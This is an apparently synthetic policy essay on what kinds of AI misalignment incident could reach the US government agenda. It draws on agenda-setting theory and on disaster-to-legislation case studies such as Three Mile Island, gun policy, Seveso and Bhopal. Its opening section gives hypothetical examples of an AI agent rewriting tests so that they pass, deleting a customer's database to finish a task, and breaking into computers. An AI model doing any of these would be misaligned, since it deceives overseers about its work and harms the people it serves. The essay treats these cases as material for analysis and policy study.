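# Which AI Incidents Would Put Misalignment on the Government Agenda

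## Focusing events, policy windows and misalignment

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that advanced AI without human values could threaten civilisation, and other researchers have repeated the warning since. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, noticed that people worried about AI risk had written a good deal about which policies governments should adopt but very little about how governments come to adopt policies. Political scientists study this as agenda setting, the process by which a few of the thousands of problems officials could take up reach the point where a government considers doing something about them. Much of their work concerns disasters, because an oil spill or a terrorist attack sometimes makes a government consider a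 problem that experts had raised for years without result.

### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to take many steps with little human direction. Suppose a company asks one to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. This is misalignment, because the agent was competent enough but used a means nobody wanted. Misuse is harm that a person directs an AI system to do, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write messages in a bank's name. A malfunction comes from a lack of competence, not an unintended aim, as when a transcription system mishears a dose and enters the wrong number in a patient's record.

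The three can look identical from outside. If an agent deletes a customer's database, an intruder may have told it to, it may have mistaken the live database for a copy, or it may have removed records that were preventing it from finishing a task. Outsiders seldom have the evidence needed to tell these causes apart, such as the agent's instructions and a log of its steps, and even a full log does not settle what the system was aiming at. Some misalignment also leaves no damage to investigate. The agent that rewrote its tests produced a passing score, so whoever checks the score has no reason to look further.

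AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for a limited incident that reveals the danger of a far worse one. The term describes what an incident reveals to someone who understands it, regardless of how many people notice. An incident known only to a laboratory's staff could therefore be a warning shot and have no political effect.

### What counts as a focusing event

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the standard definition of a focusing event in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, calls his study the gold standard among students of disaster policy, mainly because he turned a loose idea into five conditions that a researcher can check. AI incidents meet some of these conditions better than others.

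- The event is sudden. A tanker runs aground on a particular night. A company that hands its agents a little more authority each month offers no such date.
- It is relatively rare. Failures that happen every day tend to reach officials as statistics, if at all.
- People can reasonably call it harmful, or see in it the possibility of future harm. A near miss can therefore qualify, and so can a warning shot in which nobody was hurt.
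- The harm, actual or potential, falls on a definable place or "community of interest". For software the community matters more than the place: the customers of one company, say, or the hospitals that rely on one model.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it almost simultaneously. A misalignment incident could easily fail here, since a developer that catches its own model misbehaving may know for weeks before anyone else does.

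The last condition matters because insiders can use a head start. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes an event as something that forces its way onto the agenda against the wishes of those who would rather contain the dispute. With a month's notice, those people have a chance to prepare an explanation.

Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. He measured an event's size (deaths, property damage), its scope (how many people it might reasonably affect) and the change in the agenda over roughly the following two years. The theory works backwards from an event's effects, as he admits, so it is hard to use for forecasting.

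An event also needs people to take it up. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review of this literature, summarises Birkland's finding that the same event can have quite different effects depending on how interested the public already is in the field, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Conditions for policy change were nearly all favourable after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Birkland points to live television pictures of oiled wildlife in a wilderness that Americans already cared about. The spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

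Misalignment starts from a worse position. In 2019, Perry and Uuk doubted that AI risk would produce "publics", groups with more than a passing interest in an issue, because the problem seemed remote, abstract and uncertain. AI is much less remote now, but the uncertainty about causes has probably shrunk less. It is also not obvious who the aggrieved party would be, since a firm harmed by its own misaligned agent may prefer to say nothing.

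A problem can also dominate the agenda without a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, it had no single location, and it unfolded over months. Yet it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the national press. The researchers add that focusing events cannot be sharply separated from indicators, the statistics governments use to follow slow problems. The swine flu of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 produced cases so quickly that the rising count had the effect of a sudden event. A rapid run of small AI incidents might have the same effect if someone were counting them.

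### Kingdon's three streams

The phrase "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy and published his findings in 1984. He described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem because of indicators, feedback on existing programmes, or an event that gives the matter what he called "a little push". The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists refine for years and which survive if they seem technically workable, affordable and compatible with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office.

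A policy window opens when a recognised problem, an available remedy and political willingness coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur. This may be an advocate, official, lobbyist or legislator who presents a proposal they already had as the answer to the current problem. Windows do not stay open long. Bill Clinton campaigned on health reform in 1992 and made it a priority, but the window closed when his administration failed to pass its bill. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows for major change close before anyone has used them, because attention shifts to another problem before officials can work out options from scratch. A remedy therefore usually has to exist before the event. This is difficult for misalignment, because a legislator needs a more specific proposal than a general wish that AI systems have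 the right goals.

Kingdon's account also helps explain how officials will interpret an AI incident. He assumed that they work under ambiguity, which, unlike ignorance, does not go away with more facts. Perry and Uuk cite the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis's example that research can establish how AIDS spreads, but not whether it is a health, educational, political or moral issue. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers could likewise be seen as a matter of computer security, product liability or control over AI. Each interpretation has its own experts, congressional committees and remedies. The policy entrepreneur who is first to offer a persuasive interpretation has an advantage that later technical findings may not undo.

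Reaching the agenda also doesn't guarantee legislation. Signé describes how Nicole Herweg and colleagues split Kingdon's policy window in two. In an agenda window, a problem and a remedy come together to produce a proposal. In a decision window, the proposal needs enough votes from the parties and must get past anyone who holds a veto. American school shootings repeatedly capture attention but, as DeLeo and colleagues observe, do not often lead to policy change. On such a bitterly contested subject, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem to leave no room for the other's.

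### Why governments ignore signals and then overreact

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked a different question. They wanted to explain why most policies barely change for years and then a few change enormously. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, and a policy punctuation is a large, fast change after a long period of small ones. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts its explanation from the fact that governments, like people, have limited attention. Governments therefore leave most issues to small communities of specialists, who can handle thousands of subjects at once, out of the public eye. Congress and the president can deal with only a few at a time.

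Baumgartner and Jones use the term "policy monopoly" for cases where a single interest dominates such a community. A monopoly depends on institutions that control the decisions and on a policy image, the mixture of fact and emotion through which the public understands the subject. In their best-known case, civilian nuclear power, specialists kept control while the image was of economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse after opponents put forward images of danger and environmental damage.

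Venues, the institutions with authority to decide an issue, matter as much as its image. They include committees, courts, agencies and state legislatures, and advocates who fail in one can try another. A new image gives new venues a reason to take up the issue, and their involvement spreads the image further. Baumgartner and Jones call this positive feedback, in which each change amplifies the next. Ordinarily, negative feedback prevails, and the system counteracts disturbances as a thermostat does.

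American crime policy went through this in the late 1960s, when crime was rising and many cities had major disorders. Press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which of the three measures of attention drove the others. Afterwards the measures stopped moving together, and specialists regained control of crime policy.

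Why do governments not simply adjust as the evidence comes in? Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, answer with a model of how an ideal decision-maker would use information. Such a person would combine many imperfect indicators into one index:

L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ

Each I is an indicator of the state of the world, and each w is the weight it deserves, given its relevance and reliability. Policy would then follow the index, mostly in small steps. But interest groups, agencies and think tanks supply real policymakers with more indicators than anyone can read. Their attention is limited, so they weight the indicators wrongly, and an indicator's weight can stay near zero for years and then jump.

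Jones and Baumgartner use the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq as an illustration. Policymakers had plenty of information pointing to problems there, but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters showed the photographs. The main change was in how much weight policymakers gave the information. Jones and Baumgartner call the general pattern disproportionate information processing, because the size of the response bears no steady relation to the size of the signal. They test it on government budgets.

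The resistance that causes neglect also causes overreaction. Pressure builds while a policy monopoly resists it, and when the resistance fails, politicians and agencies new to the subject get involved at the same time. Most of them want change, and they often overwhelm the specialists. If this model holds for misalignment, more laboratory findings will probably do little as long as officials give them almost no weight, and a vivid incident could produce a response much larger than the incident justifies.

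In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described the rise and fall of public concern as the "issue-attention cycle". An event brings "alarmed discovery" of a problem, and concern rises sharply. People then begin to see what a solution would cost and whom it would hurt, and interest declines, often while the problem remains. Birkland concludes from this that those who want change after an event must attach their remedy to it quickly, while opponents need only delay until alarm fades and people start weighing the costs. A company facing new rules after an AI incident might therefore benefit as much from a long inquiry as from winning the argument in the first week.

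### What an event does by itself

These writers agree that events can help put an issue on the government agenda but disagree about how much they contribute, which affects what to expect from an AI incident.

Kingdon gave disasters the most credit for putting issues on the agenda. He wrote that some "simply bowl over everything standing in the way" of prominence, though he also thought that events usually need to connect with a concern people already have. In his early work, Birkland also held that disasters can force issues onto the agenda, and he added that officials learn from the policy failures disasters expose. He has since retreated from part of this, and in his 2019 conference draft he calls his original theory "rather mechanistic" and at best incomplete. He now argues that large events become symbols, and that participants in a debate give them whatever meaning suits their aims.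 In his view, an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it does not create new politics or new policy by itself.

Baumgartner and Jones argue that a policy punctuation can follow either one large event or an accumulation of minor ones. They compare policy to a pile of sand onto which grains fall one at a time, until a grain no different from the others sets off a landslide. Kristin O'Donovan's research on flood policy, which DeLeo and colleagues cite, also suggests that policy windows tend to open because of accumulated experience rather than single events. On this view, the incident that finally produces an AI law may be unremarkable, and historians will overstate its importance.

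Scholars also disagree about what happens to reform once attention fades. Downs argues that the prospect of reform fades too. Birkland's cases include changes that lasted, such as the remaking of aviation security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Baumgartner and Jones offer a way to reconcile the two, because institutions set up while attention is high, such as a new agency with a budget, can outlast it.

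Birkland's revised position seems the most useful of these for misalignment. There is little doubt that an explosion has happened, but people can dispute what a misaligned agent did, and those who stand to lose from one description will propose another. DeLeo and colleagues note that claims that nobody could have foreseen an event are consistently influential, because they let those responsible shift blame from human failure to chance. The long record of expert warnings may matter after all, because it makes such claims harder to defend.

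### Which events early US AI strategy noticed

The best evidence on how these ideas apply to AI comes from *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023) by Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University. He examined 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on its AI website. He read about 2,300 pages and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, remedies and events they discussed. He defined focusing events more loosely than Birkland did, including technical advances, AI victories at games, moves by rival powers and expressions of concern by experts, as well as protests, scandals and disasters.

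Forty of the documents cited at least one economic, technical or geopolitical event, and ten cited a protest, scandal or disaster. Economic, technical and geopolitical events made up nearly 96 per cent of all the mentions of focusing events that Schiff found. By then the press had reported wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, sexist hiring algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars, but very few of these incidents appear in the documents. Public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appear either. "Value alignment", Schiff's closest category to misalignment, was one of five social and ethical problems that together made up about 16 per cent of all the problems he coded.

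This evidence is limited because Schiff did all the coding himself, nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, and the period ends before chatbots reached the general public. An incident might also have influenced legislators or voters without appearing in an agency's strategy paper. Still, officials had clearly noticed certain kinds of AI events. Perry and Uuk cite AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a "Sputnik moment" that set off much discussion of AI's future, especially in China. A government that sees an AI event as a sign of a race with other countries has a reason to fund research and less reason to restrain its own companies.

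One of Schiff's explanations, which involves Kingdon's policy stream, is that officials took up privacy and bias more readily where they believed a technical fix existed. In 2019, the Commerce Department and its standards institute reported broad agreement that wider social and ethical considerations must shape AI standards, but no clarity about how, or about whether the science yet allowed it. Public pressure may not make up for this lack of clarity. In later work that Signé reviews, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media led congressional attention when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics.

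## Measuring policy change and finding a base rate

An estimate has to begin by defining what counts as a government response. An AI incident could lead to a dozen congressional hearings and no law, which forecasters could call either a strong response or none.

### Five levels of government response

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, illustrates all five levels of a useful scale. In March 1979, equipment failures and workers' mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt. Very little radioactivity escaped and nobody was hurt. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Matthew Kahn, 2007) studies how the House of Representatives voted after this and four other disasters, and records much of the wider response.

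- **Attention.** Voters, journalists or officials treat the matter as a problem. Support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 per cent of Americans a month before the accident to 46 per cent a month after it.
- **Official inquiry.** A public body formally investigates. President Carter set up the Kemeny Commission, which criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handling of the accident.
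- **Proposed rule.** Someone with the power to do so puts forward a specific text. One amendment would have stopped new construction permits for six months. The House rejected it by 254 votes to 135.
- **Binding rule.** A statute, regulation or executive order creates a legal duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to notify it immediately when something went wrong.
- **Lasting enforcement.** The government still applies the rule years later, with staff and money. The commission's operations centre still had people on duty day and night when Kahn wrote, 28 years after the accident.

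A response can skip a level, as when an agency issues a rule without holding an inquiry. Voluntary measures do not count as binding, even serious ones. For example, the inspection body that the nuclear industry founded in December 1979 assessed plants rigorously, but no law required it to.

To count as policy on misalignment, a measure at any level must also address the AI system's own conduct. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers while carrying out a task, though nobody intended it to. Congress might respond by requiring hospitals to secure their servers. That rule would be binding, but it wouldn't count, because it would make just as much sense if a human criminal had broken in. A law requiring developers to test whether their agents exceed their instructions would count. So would a duty to report AI incidents, if it covered cases where nobody had directed the system to do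 harm.

### Two years, and laws that were already coming

Two years is a reasonable time limit for the first four levels. A much shorter limit would give legislatures too little time, since they act slowly even when alarmed. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

The longer the time limit, the more other causes can affect policy. Kahn faced this problem when studying Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State on an old chemical dump, where the state declared a health emergency in August 1978. The House voted on Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up such sites, in 1980 and again in the mid-1980s. By then members had had time to learn that Superfund could bring federal money to their districts, so Kahn counted only votes held soon after a disaster. He also found that press coverage of these subjects returned to its usual level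 within a couple of years.

Any cut-off will misclassify some cases. Carter signed the original Superfund law in December 1980, 28 months after the Love Canal emergency, so a strict two-year limit would count that case as a failure. Whether enforcement lasts has to be checked later, perhaps after five years.

A law can also follow an event without being caused by it. In August 1950 President Truman signed a Social Security reform that raised old-age benefits by 77 per cent. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) reports that in the decade before, presidents and advisory commissions urged reform and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, but Congress enacted only two very minor changes. If a banking scandal had wiped out pensioners' savings in 1949, historians would probably credit the scandal with the reform.

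The simplest safeguard is to check which policy changes were already under way the day before the event. If a bill already had the votes it needed, the event probably changed little. If the bill had been stuck for years and then passed within months of the event, the event probably affected at least its timing. If nobody had written the proposal down before the event, the event is more likely to have shaped its content too.

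Comparing places that had a disaster with places that did not gives stronger evidence. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for 85 countries. Governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared the change in these scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of floods, storms and other natural hazards in each country, relative to that country's long-term average. Scores improved in 63 countries (74 per cent), but they did not improve more in countries with more frequent or more severe disasters. The correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

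Most of the countries with bad disasters improved, so someone who looked only at them would have concluded that disasters cause reform. The study shows how high the background rate of policy change can be. It does not rule out large effects in particular countries, because governments graded themselves and the scores may miss a dramatic new law.

### How unevenly governments respond

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the political outcomes of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, including failures as well as successes. Categories like these are a good starting point for a base rate, because a researcher can list every large earthquake or spill in a period without knowing what Congress did about it. However, Birkland mainly measured agenda change, so his results bear more on attention than on binding rules.

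Budgets provide a longer record of what governments did. If policy adjusted a little each year in response to many independent pressures, yearly changes in spending would form a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner tested this on US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The typical programme grew by about 4 per cent a year, but there were far too many tiny changes, too few moderate ones and too many enormous ones to fit a bell curve. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) extended the series to 2008, which gave almost 4,000 yearly changes. The great majority lay between a cut of 5 per cent and a rise of 15 per cent, but some increases were so large that the paper's graph groups everything above 150 per cent together to fit on the page. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found a common pattern in many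 Western democracies.

Statisticians measure this shape with kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for much of the variation:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − μ)²]²

Here x is a yearly change and μ is the mean change. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Jones and colleagues calculated kurtosis for several stages of American policymaking, expecting it to rise as decisions became harder to make. It was about 10 for *New York Times* coverage of political topics, 24 for statutes and 85 for congressional budget authority. The results did not fully match the expected order. Congressional hearings had a kurtosis of 28 or 29, higher than statutes, though holding a hearing is easier than passing a law. Executive orders, which need only the president, had a kurtosis of about 10. A few extreme cases can change kurtosis a lot, so the broad pattern is more reliable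 than the exact ranking.

None of these figures links a policy change to a particular disaster, but they do show why an average could mislead. If AI policy changes the way the rest of American policy does, most incidents will be followed by almost no change and a few by a great deal, so the average will describe hardly any real case.

### Mass shootings and laws in the opposite direction

The best evidence on whether sudden, shocking events produce legislation comes from American gun policy. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states over 25 years, along with 169 mass shootings. It counts shootings in which at least four people died and at least three of the dead had no family or romantic tie to the killer, excluding gang and drug violence. It compares the change in a state's legislation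 after a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Because nobody can predict where the next mass shooting will happen, the difference between the two changes is a fair estimate of the shooting's effect.

A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15 per cent in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. This is a large response to events that account for about 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as around 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides.

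The effect on laws was much less clear. The number of gun laws rose by 9 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Each state was passing about 2.6 gun laws a year, so even a 9 per cent rise would mean only one extra law for about every four shootings.

Some of the new laws were the opposite of what gun control campaigners wanted. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions more than doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant increase in laws tightening restrictions under either party, except after shootings that killed ten or more people, when both parties passed more of them. That exception is based on only 11 cases.

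This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers paid people to read summaries of the laws and judge their direction. Two readers agreed only about half the time, so the findings on direction rest on 37 per cent of the laws. The method also cannot detect a national response, because a shooting that changed policy in every state at once would leave no difference between states.

Direction matters for AI too, because a binding rule passed after an incident could give developers more freedom. A forecast should therefore record a rule's direction as well as its level.

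### Disasters that other news crowded out

Attention also depends on luck. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine school massacre. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief. A year earlier, on a quieter day for news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which released aid.

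*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether this was typical, using 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About 10 per cent appeared on the American networks' evening news, and 19 per cent received relief from the US disaster assistance office. Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would prove little about the effect of coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used the Olympic Games and the number of minutes that news programmes gave to their top three stories, which both affect coverage but have no connection with how bad a disaster is.

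A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. For disasters that the networks would cover only if little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. Averaged over all disasters, the effect was probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters would have received relief without coverage and most minor ones would not have received it even with coverage.

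Relief is easier to approve than legislation. At the time, an ambassador's declaration released at most $25,000 initially. Binding rules need many people to agree over many months, so these figures can't be applied directly to them. But the figures show that identical events can get different responses, and that bad timing affects middling events most.

News coverage also depends on the kind of harm. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a drought had to kill 40,000 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles from 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires drew heavy foreign coverage, floods and droughts drew much less, and coverage rose strongly with the number of deaths. An AI incident that killed nobody would therefore be less likely to get coverage, however much it worried specialists.

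### When warning shots led to international agreements

International agreements are harder to get than national laws, and the record after famous warning shots is mixed. Three Mile Island led to no international agreement. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but no radiation had crossed a border and Americans could correct the failures at home.

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and within five months states had agreed on two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, was trusted by both sides in the Cold War, and employed people who understood both reactors and treaties. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan received the same maximum severity rating, but states responded with a non-binding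 action plan.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Preparations for it began before the ozone hole was known, though people often cite it as proof that a shock can produce a treaty. Scientists published the underlying theory in 1974, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations had a negotiating framework in place and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes.

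Epidemics have produced slower or weaker results. The 2003 SARS outbreak led to a revision of existing health regulations in 2005. Ebola in 2014 led to calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement. After COVID-19, states took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States, and it includes no direct enforcement powers.

Five conditions seem to have helped in the successful cases:

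- an institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring rivals together;
- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
- harm that crossed borders;
- governments whose interests pointed the same way;
- a remedy that was ready to use.

Chernobyl met most of these conditions. COVID-19 had the institution and the cross-border harm, but governments disputed where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. An AI incident might well lack clear evidence of cause and a trusted institution. But these are a handful of famous cases, the conditions overlap, and it is easy to find reasons for a known outcome, so the conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a formula.

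### The error of studying only successes

Most accounts of disasters and reform start with a law and look back for its cause. This makes disasters seem more likely to produce reform than they are. Suppose 50 prominent disasters occur and ten lead to binding rules, a rate of 20 per cent. If a historian writes about those ten and two well-known disasters that led to no binding rules, 83 per cent of the disasters in the book will have led to rules.

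The same habit distorts conclusions about *why* laws pass. If every successful case had vivid television pictures, vividness will look decisive until someone counts the vivid disasters that changed nothing. Selecting "prominent" disasters can also bias the list, since people often remember a disaster because of the law that followed it. A fair list would use a measure available at the time, such as whether the disaster led the national news for a week.

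Kahn looked at votes and not just laws. He identified 15 House votes tied to Three Mile Island, Love Canal, the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*. On average, members were less likely to take the environmentalist side in these votes than in other environmental votes of the same year. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to shift toward the environmentalist side. Environmentalists lost three of the four votes he lists for Three Mile Island. They won the vote on a measure requiring the regulator to report to Congress on which reactors complied with its safety rules.

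One possible reason is that campaigners propose bolder measures after a disaster, expecting to settle for milder ones. Kahn acknowledges that his method does not separate out this effect. His sample also favours reform, because it includes only disasters after which Congress soon held a vote.

### A range for the base rate

No study has listed every prominent disaster in a country and counted how many led to a binding national rule within two years, so the evidence gives only rough limits on the base rate.

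Three of Kahn's five disasters, or 60 per cent, were followed within two years by a major law or binding rules. Congress passed major laws after Bhopal and the *Exxon Valdez*, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued binding rules in 1980 after Three Mile Island. Superfund missed the two-year cutoff after Love Canal by four months, and no major American nuclear law followed Chernobyl within that period. The sample leaves out the disasters Congress ignored, so the true rate for prominent disasters is probably well below 60 per cent.

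Gun policy suggests a much lower figure. Even in state legislatures, which pass gun laws often, a mass shooting had no clear effect on the total number enacted. Nationally, the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012 was among the most heavily covered shootings in the data, but the Senate blocked the main gun bill four months later. Gun policy is unusually divisive, though, so this figure is probably too low for an issue on which the parties have not yet taken fixed positions.

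A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a binding national rule follows a prominent disaster within two years is about 20 per cent, with a range of 10 to 40 per cent. The upper half of the range fits cases where a regulator already has the authority to act, and the lower half fits cases that need a new statute. The range is a judgement from a few imperfect comparisons, not a statistical confidence interval, and it depends heavily on what counts as a rule. Including every minor order from an existing agency could raise the estimate above 50 per cent, while including only statutes that would not have passed without the disaster could lower it below 10 per cent. For misalignment, the chance of a rule that addresses the AI system's own conduct must be lower still, because some of the rules that follow an incident will concern something else.

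## Chemical plant accidents and claims of sabotage

An AI incident may well cause harm in another country, and the company involved may well say that a person caused it deliberately. A base rate hides both features, but chemical accidents offer evidence on them. The deadliest one happened in India and contributed to an American law, and a company or a federal agency attributed two of the best-known accidents to a crime.

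### Seveso and the European directive

On 10 July 1976 the ICMESA chemical plant north of Milan released a cloud containing dioxin, a long-lasting poison, over the town of Seveso and the surrounding area. Eunews (2026) blames increased production and poorly managed procedures. The release exposed thousands of people and led to a long clean-up, but killed nobody outright.

In June 1982 the European Community adopted what is usually called the Seveso Directive. IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022) explains that the directive dealt with fires, explosions and massive leaks, not routine pollution. Plants holding specified dangerous substances had to have safety reports and emergency plans, and the public had to know what to do in an accident.

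The directive that followed the Seveso accident took 71 months to adopt. *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1982) cites a proposal published in August 1979, three years after the accident, and formal opinions on it from July 1980. Member states then had until January 1984 to comply. Under the two-year limit used for the base rate, Seveso counts as having led to nothing. Yet the rules have lasted more than four decades, because the Community and its successor, the European Union, replaced the directive with updated versions in 1996 and 2012.

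CORDIS's *Control of major accident hazards involving dangerous substances* describes the Seveso Directive as a response to three accidents, at Flixborough, Beek and Seveso, although its nickname refers only to the last. Explosions killed 28 people at Flixborough in England in 1974 and 14 at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975, while the Seveso accident caused no immediate deaths. The case fits Baumgartner and Jones's view that several events can build up pressure before policy changes.

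Seven of the Community's ten members in 1982 accepted new duties after accidents in other countries. This is weak evidence that harm abroad leads governments to act, because the Community existed partly to make common rules and its members had similar chemical plants near one another's borders.

### Bhopal, Institute and the right-to-know law

Bhopal is a harder test, because India was far away and the United States shared no rule-making body with it. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, began to leak from a pesticide plant there. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents* (Montgomery, 1986) put the deaths at 2,000 or more. Many others died later from the effects of the gas. In 2004, Amnesty International calculated that these later deaths had reached 15,000,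 according to the Center for Effective Government's *Lessons of Bhopal*.

Indian authorities reacted within days. CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010) reports that the state government set up a judicial inquiry on 6 December and that police arrested Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, when he reached Bhopal the next day. They held him for only a few hours.

The American government's first substantial response was a voluntary programme to help towns plan for chemical emergencies, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in June 1985. The agency published a list of 403 acutely dangerous chemicals and guidance on writing a plan, but offered no money. Several state officials told congressional auditors that they had not used the programme because it was voluntary and unfunded.

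In August 1985, a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, leaked aldicarb oxime, a toxic chemical. Mike Tony of the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* reports that the leak sent at least 135 people to hospital. Nobody died. After the leak, the House and the Senate passed bills with mandatory requirements, and the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act became law in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal and 14 months after Institute.

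The Institute leak probably mattered because it undercut the American chemical industry's response to Bhopal, which was to point to its own safety record. The leak came only eight months after Bhopal, from a plant in the United States owned by the same company. EPA's *25 Years of EPCRA* attributes the law to both accidents and says that Bhopal was the first to raise public demand for information. We can't tell from the dates whether Congress would have acted on Bhopal alone.

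American plants had been leaking chemicals all along. In December 1985, EPA published a study of 6,928 accidental releases in the United States, 468 of which had caused a total of 138 deaths and 4,717 injuries. The study focused on events that could cause sudden, large-scale harm, so it is not a count of all leaks. In Jones and Baumgartner's terms, Bhopal seems to have led officials to give more weight to a problem they already had.

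Congress also had an existing remedy to draw on. States began passing laws in the late 1970s that entitled workers to know which hazardous substances they handled, and the federal workplace safety agency issued a similar standard for manufacturing in 1983. Some states and cities extended the idea to people living near a plant. By 1986 about 23 states had community right-to-know laws, although Montgomery doesn't separate those passed before Bhopal from those passed after it. Congress could also attach the right-to-know proposal to a Superfund bill. The taxes that paid for Superfund, the clean-up programme created after Love Canal, expired in 1985, so Congress had a strong reason to pass new Superfund legislation regardless of Bhopal.

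The 1986 law required companies to report the hazardous chemicals they held and released, and states to set up local committees to plan for emergencies, but it did not require anyone to make a leak less likely. Montgomery wanted mandatory prevention measures too, and found only one state, New Jersey, that required companies to plan for prevention. In 1990 Congress gave EPA the power to write prevention rules, and EPA issued the first ones in 1996, more than eleven years after Bhopal. The 1986 measures, which states had already tried, passed quickly, but the more demanding prevention rules took much longer.

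### Union Carbide's claim of sabotage

Blaming one person for a disaster is common in other industries too, such as a pilot after an air crash or a trader after a bank failure, but at Bhopal the person blamed was accused of a deliberate crime.

Union Carbide's explanation became more definite as the lawsuits advanced. According to a news report reposted on Sikh Heritage Education, the company first hinted at sabotage when Anderson returned from Bhopal shortly after the disaster. For most of 1985 it said only that it could not rule out sabotage, and it accepted that water might have entered the storage tank by accident. By December, Anderson was telling employees that "all the evidence points to a deliberate act". The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* noted that a federal court in New York was then about to decide whether claims worth billions of dollars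 should be heard in the United States or India. The company later said that its investigation was focused on a disgruntled employee. According to Time, an earlier report in a London newspaper suggested that this man might have wanted to spoil a batch of the chemical after an argument with his supervisor.

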